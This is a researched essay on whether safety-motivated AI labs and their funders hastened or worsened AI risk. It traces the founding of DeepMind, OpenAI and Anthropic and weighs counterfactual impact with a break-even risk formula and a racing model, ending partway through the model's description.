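# How safety-motivated and mission-driven actors may add to AI risk, and the evidence against

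## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The leaders of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say it could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei warned the United Nations Security Council. Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Altman said people could lose control of the future to AI. Both asked governments to set safeguards, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

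Their employees can be blunter. Two weeks before the Council met, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Anthropic was then preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, called this combination a contradiction.

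In 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion, the news site Vox asked whether the company was making AI safer than it would otherwise be, or only more powerful. The same question applies to Anthropic's rivals and their funders.

### A claim about effects

The claim is that people and organisations who tried in good faith to make advanced AI safer, or to build it for the public good, have hastened its arrival or made it more dangerous than it would have been without them. Someone can hold this view and still think well of those people, as Shaya Zarkesh does in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in 2026. He describes a company that selects for altruists, under a chief executive who cares immensely about the world, but writes that he is no longer confident that the world is better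 off because Anthropic existed.

A different accusation, often confused with this one, is that the talk of danger is a pretence that helps to sell products or shares. For example, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Amodei published an essay on slowing down eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a related complaint about OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits. Both are charges about honesty. Proof that Amodei is sincere would refute the accusation of pretence, but it would not settle what effects his actions have. Proof of insincerity would not settle that either, since a company that tested a model purely for publicity would still have tested it. The essayist Alberto takes Amodei at his word for this reason in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where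 he sees no need to reject the message in order to find flaws in it.

Good intentions have caused harm before. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, recall that chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and fire extinguishers and damaged the ozone layer without knowing it. They class such cases as accidents and distinguish them from indifference, where a company knows of a harm and continues for profit, as tobacco firms did. Safety-motivated developers do not fit either category well. Their leaders foresaw that they might speed up AI development and went ahead because they expected to prevent more harm than they caused, so if they were wrong, their error was in that estimate.

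### The actors

A safety-motivated actor is a person or organisation whose stated and plausible reason for acting is to reduce harm from advanced AI. A mission-driven actor says it puts a public purpose, such as benefiting humanity, above profit. Many organisations are both, but the two motives differ on how soon advanced AI should arrive. Earlier AI is a benefit to someone whose mission is to cure diseases, but to someone motivated by the danger it is a drawback that some other benefit has to outweigh. One person can have both motives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he came to AI from biology in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, and that the risks then made him wonder whether to work in the field at all.

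Five laboratories matter most:

- DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014.
- OpenAI, which Altman and Elon Musk helped to start in 2015 as a non-profit organisation.
- Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees launched in 2021.
- xAI, which Musk started in 2023. He answered Amodei's call to slow down with the words "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* records.
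- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 with the aim in its name as its only product.

Around them stand people who build no large models but may still affect the pace:

- Funders. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists early investments in DeepMind by Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy; and $500 million for Anthropic from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
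- Evaluators, who test what models can do and how they might fail. Amodei gave the non-profit METR as an example of the outsiders who should have desks, badges and company computers inside Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).
- Forecasters, such as AI Impacts, which launched in 2014 and surveys researchers about when AI will reach particular abilities.
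- Advocates, such as the Future of Life Institute, which also dates from 2014. Remmelt notes that Musk attended its 2015 conference and afterwards co-founded OpenAI.

The claim could be true of some actors and false of others. An early investor in DeepMind and an evaluator who tests finished models can change the pace of AI development in very different ways.

### How the race works

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the laboratories that build them. Because the best systems keep improving, a laboratory that stops improving its models falls behind the frontier, usually within months.

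Building a frontier model begins with pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, predicts what comes next, and adjusts its internal numbers whenever it is wrong. Later stages refine the pretrained model. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it towards outputs that people prefer. Because these stages build on pretraining, the date pretraining starts strongly affects when the model is finished. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that when Anthropic wanted to show restraint in November 2026, it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

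Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Amodei distinguishes ordinary assistance, such as a model that writes code for its developers, from the full case, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. He considers the first already under way and wants a law against rushing into the second, which would make anyone with a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. RSI makes a small lead more valuable, because a developer a few months ahead could turn that lead into a permanent one. But Amjad Masad, who heads the software company Replit, told Olson that he foresees bottlenecks that will take years to clear.

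Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster or take less care because others might get ahead. In Grey and Segerie's account, one company cuts its safety testing and releases sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their testing to match. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but all of them spend less on safety than they would have liked. Grey and Segerie argue that drug companies compete just as hard without this result because regulators require tests before a sale and courts punish failures.

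A company with good motives still faces this pressure, and a careful newcomer adds another competitor for the others to watch. People disagree about how far the pressure excuses anyone. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and results from the companies' choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

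### Three outcomes

Arguments about whether a laboratory "made things worse" tend to run together several things that can move in opposite directions.

Acceleration means a given level of AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. It leaves alignment researchers and lawmakers less time, but also brings forward whatever good the technology does.

Care covers how developers train, test, guard and release their systems. Earlier arrival does not necessarily mean less care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, treats the two separately in a mathematical model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the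 chance of disaster. When each firm has more resources, the expected arrival always comes sooner, but the danger on arrival can go up or down. The model does not measure any real company, but its result means that anyone who argues that earlier arrival is more dangerous needs to give a further reason.

The remaining outcome is cooperation, meaning how easily rival companies and rival states can agree on limits and trust one another to keep them. Laboratories influence this through what they build and how they talk about their competitors. Altman told the Security Council that a company which believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. Some of the difficulty comes from governments. At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected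 new global governance of AI, and that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

Zarkesh's assessment of Anthropic shows how one actor can both reduce risk and add to it. He credits it with valuable alignment research and with precedents for safety and transparency, which count as care. He faults it for speeding up the race and for a hawkish attitude to China and to Anthropic's competitors that has, in his view, held back agreement. Slowing down can also involve a trade-off. Anthropic has argued that a slowdown would be good in itself but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In that case, powerful AI would come later but from less careful developers.

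### Counterfactual impact

To assess any of the three outcomes, we have to estimate the actor's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor.

Suppose a laboratory run by researchers worried about AI risk finishes a powerful system in January, and its nearest rival, working independently, would have finished an equivalent one in July. Without the first laboratory, the world would get such a system six months later, so the laboratory's counterfactual impact on timing is six months. This is true even though its staff wrote all of their system's code, because the world would have had an equivalent system anyway.

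Now suppose the rival depended on the first laboratory. Its investors committed money only after they saw that laboratory's early results, and its engineers learned the method from that laboratory's papers. Without that laboratory, the rival would have finished three years after January. An observer would still see a six-month gap between the two, but the first laboratory's counterfactual impact would be three years. Saying "they built it" can therefore overstate or understate what an actor caused.

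A verdict on Anthropic alone may differ from a verdict on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together, because a group of laboratories can bring a development forward even if removing any one of them would change nothing. Suppose two safety-motivated laboratories both finish in January, and an independent rival would have finished in July. Removing either laboratory would not change the date, because the other would still finish in January, but removing both would delay it by six months.

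Remmelt put the relevant question to funders, asking what would have happened if their money had not been available when the laboratories were starting up. DeepMind's success might well have drawn in competitors anyway, with other backers and a different sales pitch. That would not fully clear the funders, because without their money the competitors might have started a month later or five years later, and we cannot know which.

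The result also depends on the comparison. A company's effect can be compared with what would have happened without it, or with what would have happened if the same people had acted differently, for instance by staying at OpenAI or by running a laboratory that kept a step behind the frontier. A company can come out well in the first comparison and badly in the second. As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one can also be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the moment requires.

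### The two positions

People who think safety-motivated developers reduce AI risk assume that someone will build powerful AI whatever they do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that refusing to build it either forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic has sought a middle way. In the sequel he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, and that a careful, commercially significant company can get rivals to copy its safeguards, which he calls a race to the top. On this argument, the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, told Vox that safety research needs experiments on frontier models, and that a laboratory may have to build those models to get access to them.

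Those who think safety motivation has added to the danger point to the careful companies' effects on other developers. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic accelerated the race significantly by pushing the frontier forward itself, by helping Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company which races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top induces its rivals to join both races, which is not worth it if the "top" is itself inadequate.

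The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei accepts that his strategy works better if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic set good precedents. They disagree about how large these effects are, but neither has measured them. Both are offering judgements, Amodei as the head of the company and Zarkesh as someone who quit it. Olson's sharper complaint is that the case for racing carefully is circular, because if caution is always the more dangerous course, nothing could ever make the company stop. To answer her, Amodei's side needs to point to tests that rivals adopted or releases they held back because of Anthropic, and to show that these were worth the time lost.

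## Founding a laboratory because the existing ones are not trusted

The idea of building a dangerous technology before somebody worse does is older than AI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would make the first atomic bomb. He helped draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. The two men warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and said that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

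The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and the German army soon started a uranium project. But in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the researchers who carried on never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 and learned from them how little Germany had achieved. The American project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

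Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany would not build one. He recalled in 1985 that some colleagues stayed to see whether the physics worked, some because they hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

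The letter probably changed less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt's first uranium committee spent very little, and the United States made a serious commitment only after British scientists, who also feared Germany, reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The shared fear is easier to credit with hastening the bomb than any one person who acted on it.

The founders of AI laboratories reasoned much as Szilard did, but their situation was different. He feared an enemy state that no outsider could inspect or regulate. OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind, a rival that published much of its research and operated under British and American law, so they had options he lacked, such as joining it or lobbying for rules. But DeepMind was making progress. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, three months after OpenAI launched.

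The dangers also differ. An atomic bomb mostly threatens people when its owner decides to use it, so it matters a great deal who owns it. An AI system that nobody knows how to control could be dangerous whoever builds it, so winning the race would not remove the danger. The Manhattan Project was also a single government programme, whereas a new AI laboratory has to compete for staff and money from the start.

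This competition can turn one founder's distrust into pressure on everyone else. Someone who believes that advanced AI is coming whatever they do, and who distrusts whoever is ahead, decides it would be better to get there first and starts a laboratory. The new laboratory has to hire from the same small pool of researchers as the leader and impress the same investors. The leader pays more to keep its staff and has a new reason to hurry. Later, some people in or around the new laboratory come to distrust it too, and a few leave to start another.

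### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had no leading laboratory to distrust when they began in 2010, but they thought human-level AI was coming and was dangerous. Shane Legg, one of the three founders, said in 2011 that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part. He called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He also raised the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

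Ambition is just as easy to find among founders' motives. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, wanted to build general AI in order to do science with it. The Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Hassabis took up AI out of fear of it.

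The AI safety movement helped DeepMind find money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had been warning about AI for years, hosted an annual conference on the subject with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. His pitch had little to do with the dangers of AI. He spent a year preparing for the meeting and decided to interest Thiel by talking about chess, in particular the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Business Insider reported that Thiel invited the founders back the next day and went on to invest about $2.25 million. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and said he had also been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

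A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. This suggests that money from people who already took AGI seriously mattered most in the first two years, and that other investors would have been easier to find afterwards. DeepMind still ran short of money, which led to its sale to Google in 2014 for roughly $500 million, with a promise from Google to set up a safety and ethics board. Founders who worried about AI had thus sold Google a laboratory devoted to building AGI, and this alarmed the founders of OpenAI.

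### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up pay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

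A month later Altman proposed that the mission should be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, because he thought a future with widely spread power would be safest. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". That November, in an email OpenAI has since published, he planned bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. These messages were private and written years before any lawsuit, so they are good evidence that the concern for safety was real. They also show that the founders put the laboratory first. The pair had been preparing a letter in favour of regulation, but Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

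In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, "to try to kill it". The next day OpenAI raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked the staff to promise to ignore other offers. By February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman to pay whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

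The researchers who joined OpenAI did not do it for the pay. New recruits could expect about $300,000 a year including bonus, while one candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock. Brockman later noted that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had in effect given up millions by leaving Google. Rivalry is harder to rule out as a motive, at least for Musk. He had tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, and he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would mean "one mind to rule the world".

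The founders heard the main objection to their plan within a month. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is withheld in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed. He replied that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and if progress could suddenly become very fast, openness would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment.

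By July 2017 Sutskever had listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, an overwhelming advantage in hardware, and growth from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI was also supplying methods to its competitor DeepMind. Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump.

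### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, including more capable AI. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the front of the field would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. A seat at such a laboratory would let Karnofsky argue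 for alignment research, help the foundation understand the field, and make safety a more respectable career for leading researchers.

The foundation said openly that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and that it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people judging whether OpenAI deserved trust were therefore close friends and future relatives of people who worked there, though this does not show that the foundation's stated reasons were false.

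Within weeks, Ben Hoffman objected in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

The grant was not trivial, however. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave it less than $45 million while it was a non-profit, and other donors together gave over $90 million. If the second figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the total. OpenAI did not necessarily depend on that money. It was already more than a year old and had other backers, so without the grant it might have looked for investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. Or the extra funds may have paid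 for experiments that made later investors more interested. AI research is so unpredictable that both possibilities are hard to rule out.

Karnofsky has since defended the decision in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not think this was the only consideration, and said that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. Board business is mostly confidential, so outsiders can do little to check what he achieved there. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to launch Anthropic.

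### The founders fall out

OpenAI was founded out of distrust, and by the summer of 2017 its founders also distrusted one another. They agreed that they needed far more money and were discussing a for-profit company. According to a text message from Brockman, Musk thought that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. But they could not agree on who would control the company. In August Shivon Zilis, an adviser who passed messages between them, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had one apparently non-negotiable demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI. His colleagues now wanted protection against Musk, who had earlier worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts.

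Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of using his $38 million in donations to build a company that investors now value at more than $850 billion. According to TechCentral.ie's account of the trial, OpenAI replied that Musk left after failing to win majority control and then became a competitor. Brockman testified that during one confrontation he thought Musk was going to hit him.

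The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He said that OpenAI essentially came about because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for putting human survival ahead of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The emails suggest that this account is too simple. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, by which time he had already agreed to Altman's plan. Other accounts put the quarrel earlier, so the insult may have made Musk receptive, but Altman made the proposal and gave Google as his reason.

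Musk also testified that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Altman defended OpenAI's restructuring as the only way to raise the money it needed (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

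On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. The trial put a great deal of evidence about motives on the record, but, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors did not rule on the central accusation that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

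### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI while working there. Many had held senior positions, and they told Vox that they left to build a company that put safety first from the start. Dario Amodei later gave a less pointed explanation, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. That account is consistent with both a safety motive and a desire to be in charge. No lawsuit has made the founders' emails from that period public, so anyone judging their reasons has to rely mostly on what they have said since.

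The way Anthropic's founders structured the company is some evidence of what worried them. They made it a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. In 2023 they added a trust whose members own no part of the company and would eventually choose three of its five directors. Founders who wanted only to get rich would have had little reason to create a body that could remove them.

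Anthropic's founders, who no longer trusted OpenAI, also had large commercial plans. In a 2023 pitch deck, the company sought up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Vox observed that the argument for raising billions to do safety research could look self-serving. By then Anthropic had also taken about $400 million from Google. Altman had started OpenAI, six years before Anthropic was founded, so that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first.

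### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in 2023, nine years after he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he registered xAI the same month. When he presented the company in July, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. His theory of safety was that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy.

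Among these laboratories, xAI has the weakest evidence that safety was the deciding motive for its founding. By 2023 Musk could have backed any of several laboratories with similar aims. He also had a long personal quarrel with Altman and a commercial interest in catching up. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued his lawsuit was a tactic to slow a rival, which he denied. But he had warned about AI for nearly a decade before he sold a chatbot, so it is hard to dismiss his fear as insincere.

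Sutskever took longer to break with OpenAI. In November 2023 he voted with its board to remove Altman, and within days said publicly that he deeply regretted his part. He left in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned only one product and promised to structure the business to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

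A company with nothing on sale puts less pressure on its rivals, because they have no new product to compete with. It still needs researchers and money. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had released no product, and Meta hired Gross away that summer after trying to buy the company. Sutskever has since become less sure that keeping the work secret until it is finished is best, and has said it is valuable for people to see powerful AI as it develops.

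### Monopoly, and whether they would have done it anyway

Musk was right that Google was ahead in the mid-2010s. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 and OpenAI had 600. If Google had reached AGI alone, a few executives would have decided what to do with it. Brockman argued in 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

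Whether that is a good argument depends on which danger is greater. If the main risk is that an owner abuses the technology, several owners are safer than one, provided they can restrain each other. If the main risk is losing control of the AI, each new developer is another chance for something to go wrong, and a single cautious leader might be safer than several nervous ones. The founders believed in both dangers, but their remedy addressed abuse by a monopolist far more directly than loss of control.

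Founding new laboratories also worked only in part. Google no longer leads alone, but OpenAI was relying on discounted computing from Microsoft within a year of its launch, Anthropic turned to Google, and xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Training frontier models costs so much that breaking a monopoly has mostly meant bringing in other very rich companies.

Many of these people would also have worked on AI anyway. This is most plausible for Hassabis and Legg, who wanted to build general AI before there was a race to build it. It is also plausible for OpenAI's early researchers, several of whom came from Google or had offers from Facebook, where they would have done similar research. But moving them into a new organisation could still change what they worked on. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, people at DeepMind looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force,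 and around 2019 they underestimated how much models would improve with scale. If OpenAI's researchers had stayed at Google, the company might have been slower to bet on very large models, though nobody knows by how much.

The reply is weakest for Musk, who had no AI laboratory of his own in 2015 and says OpenAI exists because of his quarrel with Page.

Each new laboratory also made Altman's premise that AI was coming anyway easier to believe. In 2015 he could point to DeepMind and a few large technology companies. When the founders of Anthropic reasoned the same way, they had to consider OpenAI as well, and by 2023 Musk could add Anthropic to the list.

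## When joining the race lowers or raises total risk

Founders who believe that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a worse developer will build it if they don't, are betting that joining the race will lower total risk. It will if their laboratory ends up in front and takes more care than the rival would have, or if the rival copies some of that care. Joining raises total risk if it speeds everyone up enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra care.

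### The break-even calculation

Suppose that without the new laboratory, a rival would certainly be in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether entry helps then depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that the careful entrant leads instead
- r_o, the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads
- r_s, the risk if the entrant leads
- i, the amount by which the entrant's influence lowers the risk when a rival leads
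- D, the risk added because AI arrives sooner and everyone has less time to prepare

Without the entrant, the risk is r_o. With the entrant, it is q × r_s, plus (1 − q) × (r_o − i), plus D. Entry therefore lowers the risk when:

q(r_o − r_s) + (1 − q)i > D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the entrant has a 30% chance of leading, the risk is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if the entrant leads, and the entrant has no influence on anyone else. The left side of the formula is then 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points, so entry helps only if the lost time adds less than 3 points of risk. The entrant would halve the risk if it led, but the expected benefit is only 30% of that reduction because the rival still has a 70% chance of leading.

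If the entrant has to cut corners to keep up with competitors, and its own risk rises to 16%, the margin falls further, to 1.2 points. If it also persuades rivals to adopt safeguards that lower their risk by 2 points, the margin rises to 2.6. More than half of that margin comes from the entrant's influence on rivals, which is why so much of the case for Anthropic depends on its "race to the top".

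But i can also be negative, because the pressure that raised the entrant's risk may also raise its rivals' risk. If their risk rises by 2 points, the left side drops to −0.2, and entry does harm even if no time is lost.

The gap between r_o and r_s also has to be wide, because a laboratory that is only slightly safer than its rivals reduces risk very little by winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) modelled subsidies for safety-conscious developers and found that they did not reliably improve safety unless those developers were much more careful than their competitors.

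The calculation also assumes that the rival would have raced anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for states, arguing that when one side races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If these papers are right, an American developer that hurries because of China may help to create the competitor it fears, and the risk would have been lower than r_o had it not hurried.

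### Which terms anyone can measure

Test scores and revenue show which laboratory is ahead today, but q has to be forecast because it is the chance of leading at some future moment when leading matters most.

The two risks are harder to estimate. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so there is no accident rate to consult. An outsider can compare how thoroughly two companies test their models, but cannot say how many percentage points of risk a given test removes. Estimating i is hard for the same reason. We can list the practices that rivals have copied from the careful companies, but converting that list into a reduction in risk takes judgement.

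D has two parts: how many months sooner the entrant brings powerful AI, and how much risk each lost month adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate the second part. He models a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. An extra month gives safety researchers more time to learn but also exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer.

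In his main scenario the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Slowing it by a month lowers that probability by about two percentage points. Scaling his figures down to the 20% risk in the example above gives about one point a month. At that rate, an entrant with a 3-point margin would do more harm than good if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about three months. For an entrant with a 1.2-point margin, the limit is about five weeks.

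This is a rough guide at best. Gan took his main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. The months he considers also fall within the takeoff, when the danger is greatest. A month lost in 2016, when few people were working on alignment, may have mattered much less, or more if that month would have given the field a longer start. A slower takeoff could even increase the risk by prolonging exposure, if all the danger came at a constant rate from having powerful systems in use and none came from training new ones.

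Some people would also object to counting only risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and in many of the paper's scenarios the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. This argument adds a benefit of speed that the break-even formula leaves out, but it does not make D smaller. People who give more weight to future generations will value the benefit of speed less.

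### Racing to the precipice

The formula treats the risks as fixed, but developers choose how much care to take, and their choices depend on who else is racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a much-cited model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

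A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

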